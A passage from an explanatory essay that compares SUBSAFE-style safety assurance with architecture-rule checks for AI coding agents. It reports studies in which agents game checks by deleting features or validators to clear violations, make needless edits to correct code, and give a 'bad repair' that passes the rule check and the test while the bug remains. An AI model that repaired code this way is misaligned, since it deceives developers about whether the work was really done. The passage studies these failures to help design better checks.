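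The Navy also improved the ballast system and the flood valves after the accident. Those changes might have prevented later losses even without the signatures and audits, and the Navy had no similar fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison. The loss of Scorpion doesn't provide that comparison, because the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes, and Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. SUBSAFE was also chosen for study because it had succeeded, as were the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied.

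Better evidence comes from the submarine San Francisco, which hit an underwater mountain at full force in January 2005. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked and the ship returned to port under its own power. The collision tested both parts of SUBSAFE's aim directly, though only once. Audits in the 1980s found that people had become complacent and practice had slipped. Counting losses would not have revealed this, because no certified submarine had been lost.

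Neither Leveson nor Sullivan gives a total cost for SUBSAFE. About 40,000 people take part, many from private contractors. Strict standards made some parts scarce in the 1960s, and inspections lengthened overhauls, which is why the Navy was tempted to skip the inspections for Scorpion. When managers complain that the requirements will delay a new submarine, the requirements still apply. Few commercial software companies would accept such delays for a whole product, but they might for a small part of it, such as the code that handles payments or passwords.

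### Telling agents the rules

A signed record for every edit is impractical when agents edit faster than people can read, so software has to do much of the checking. Many projects instead rely on an instruction file that the agent loads at the start of each session, which is a weaker safeguard.

Ghimire and Damian checked such files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. An estimated 2.2% of the files and folders they named were wrong, but the rules were less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which, the code already broke 33 (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. One file had a rule against using a library in business code that used it in 107 places. Most of the code that broke the rules was older than the instruction file, so teams seem to have been writing down the structure they wanted.

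An agent then receives a rule along with many examples of code that breaks it. Sun and colleagues found that agents readily copy insecure code from the same project. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A team can also record the existing violations as a fixed baseline and reject any new ones.

New violations were rare, appearing in 5 of 1,728 commits that agents had helped to make (0.29%) and in 9 of 5,752 others (0.16%). The difference could easily be due to chance. But even at 0.29% per commit, a project has a 77% chance of at least one new violation within 500 commits.

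Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested whether better-written guidance helps. Six models built a small task-management program from the same design, presented in five forms: plain prose, diagrams with lists of constraints, a formal description of the web interface, the C4 architecture notation, and interfaces written in code with explicit rules. An AI judge scored the 90 programs out of 10.

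Form hardly mattered for the strongest model, Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores differed by only 0.17 between the best and worst forms, compared with 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, built a third of the required web operations from prose and all of them from the code interfaces. Each combination had only three trials, and no form was best for every model. Today's leading models are stronger than all six, so form probably matters little for them.

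Withholding the design made more difference. Sonnet 4.6's average score fell from 8.42 with the prose design to 5.08 with only the list of features. Part of that fall was inevitable, because the judge marked the programs against a design the agent had never seen.

More requirements can also make programs work less well. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which added structural constraints cut the share of tests passed by 27 percentage points on average. In the first version of that study, *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), agents built the same web service each time and were judged by the same 291 checks, while the researchers added requirements for a layered structure, a particular database and a library for accessing it. The more capable agents' pass rate fell by 30 points, from about 78% to 49%.

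But a database also requires more code, and faults in the code that handles data caused about 45% of the logic failures. In one step, four of the agents received only the layering rule. Two of them then passed slightly more checks than before, while the pass rates of the other two fell by 14.5 and 28.9 points. The 27-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of one structural rule.

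Models struggle to follow long lists of rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), most models could satisfy every constraint 90% of the time only when given one or two, and the best could handle about six. Agents can also lose a rule partway through a job, when the session gets too long and software condenses the earlier part. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models and found that condensing raised violations of a rule against emailing outsiders by 62 percentage points. A check that runs outside the agent still works after the agent has lost the rule.

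### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a program keeps a shop's orders in a database, and cancelled orders must never count as sales. The developers put all the code that reads the database in one folder, storage, where a function leaves out the cancelled orders:

```
storage/orders.py

import sqlite3

def orders_for(shop_id):
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT id, total FROM orders "
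        "WHERE shop_id = ? AND cancelled = 0", [shop_id]).fetchall()
```

A Python file has to import a module such as sqlite3 before it can open this kind of database, so the developers write the rule "only files in storage may import sqlite3". If everyone follows it, a reviewer can find every query by reading the storage folder.

Somebody asks an agent for a function that adds up a shop's sales, and it writes this:

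```
reports/sales.py

import sqlite3

def total_sales(shop_id):
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE shop_id = ?", [shop_id])
    return sum(total for (total,) in rows)
```

The test saves two orders, of 30 and 20, and expects 50. It passes, because neither order is cancelled. The function has a latent defect that will inflate the figures once a customer cancels. A tool that reads the import statements in every file catches it without knowing anything about cancellations:

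```
FAILED  reports/sales.py, line 1: imports sqlite3
Rule:   only files in storage may import sqlite3
Goal:   keep total_sales, but get the orders through storage
```

A good repair uses the existing function, which also corrects the sum:

```
reports/sales.py

from storage.orders import orders_for

def total_sales(shop_id):
    return sum(total for (_id, total) in orders_for(shop_id))
```

A bad repair moves the import and leaves the query as it was:

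```
storage/query.py

import sqlite3

def run(sql, values):
    return sqlite3.connect("shop.db").execute(sql, values).fetchall()

reports/sales.py

from storage.query import run

def total_sales(shop_id):
    rows = run("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE shop_id = ?", [shop_id])
    return sum(total for (total,) in rows)
```

Both the rule check and the test now pass, but the function still counts cancelled orders. The program is arguably worse than before, because any other file can now use "run" to send any command to the database. The developers could add a rule against database commands outside storage, and a test with a cancelled order. An even shorter way to satisfy the rule is to delete reports/sales.py and its test.

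### Repair by deletion

Agents do delete features to get rid of a violation. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a rule specific to the project, such as which layer may use which. Three Anthropic models tried to repair each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where a violation is and what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure also reports whether the agent has removed a file that the pull request added, and Wynter repeated the runs with this check turned off.

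The table counts a repair only if the code compiled and kept its feature. Each figure covers 125 runs.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, checker without deletion check | Repaired, full checker | Runs that removed the feature (alone / without deletion check / full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 54% | 69% | 13 / 19 / 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% | 31 / 29 / 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 85% | 93% | 44 / 17 / 0 |

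Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed the feature most often when it worked alone. If Wynter had checked only whether the defect was gone, Fable's success rate would have been 80% instead of 45%. The effect of the deletion check is the best isolated in the experiment, because the runs with and without it differed in nothing else. The check clearly raised the repair rate for the two smaller models, but Fable's 8-point gain could be due to chance.

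The gain from the checker as a whole is harder to interpret. Agents without the checker mostly had to guess the projects' rules, although four of the ten projects had instruction files that covered some of them. These agents also got different instructions and no second attempt. On the few defects that were visible from the code, they succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Much of the gain may therefore come from being told the rule, and Wynter did not test agents that received the full list of rules without the checker. Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, though the scoring did not use CodeAssure.

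Together, nine free code checkers found only 8 of the 31 defects, because they did not contain the projects' rules. Somebody has to write those rules first, but checking is cheap once they exist. Sonnet with the checker cost $0.17 per pull request, excluding licences, compared with $0.91 for Fable alone.

Wynter also gave the agents five pull requests with nothing wrong. When asked to review them and fix any problems, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and removed the feature in the other 20%. With the checker, no agent changed any code, but those agents had been told to fix the reported findings, and there were none. The needless edits are still a concern because each one could break something.

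A checker can also make an agent less thorough. One pull request had broken four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. Without the checker, Haiku fixed all four calls in every run. With it, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs.

### Properties that such rules miss

The deletion check looks for missing or emptied files, so it can't detect when only part of a file's code is deleted. In 21 of the Python repairs that Wynter examined, 8 of them made with the full checker, the agent had deleted a validator that used a forbidden import. The file was still there and the layering rule held, but nothing checked the data any more, and no rule required that anything should.

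Import rules also miss much of what people mean by architecture. Canedo estimates that software could check about 80% of his design. His automated check gave 96.8% to the programs that Sonnet 4.6 had built without any design, but the AI judge gave them only 3 out of 10 for following his design's constraints. In 11 of the 90 main trials, the check found no violation but the judge scored compliance at 5 or lower. In some of these programs, one service received another as an argument and called it directly, which an import rule can't detect. The judge may have been wrong in some cases, since a second AI judge agreed with it only moderately.

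Other properties have little to do with which file uses which. No import rule would have caught the small delays in the web service example, Debian's weak keys or the defect in Microsoft's gateways.

A check for whether people understand the system well enough to repair it is even harder to write. SUBSAFE's auditors at least test part of this understanding by assessing what the people doing the work know about the requirements.
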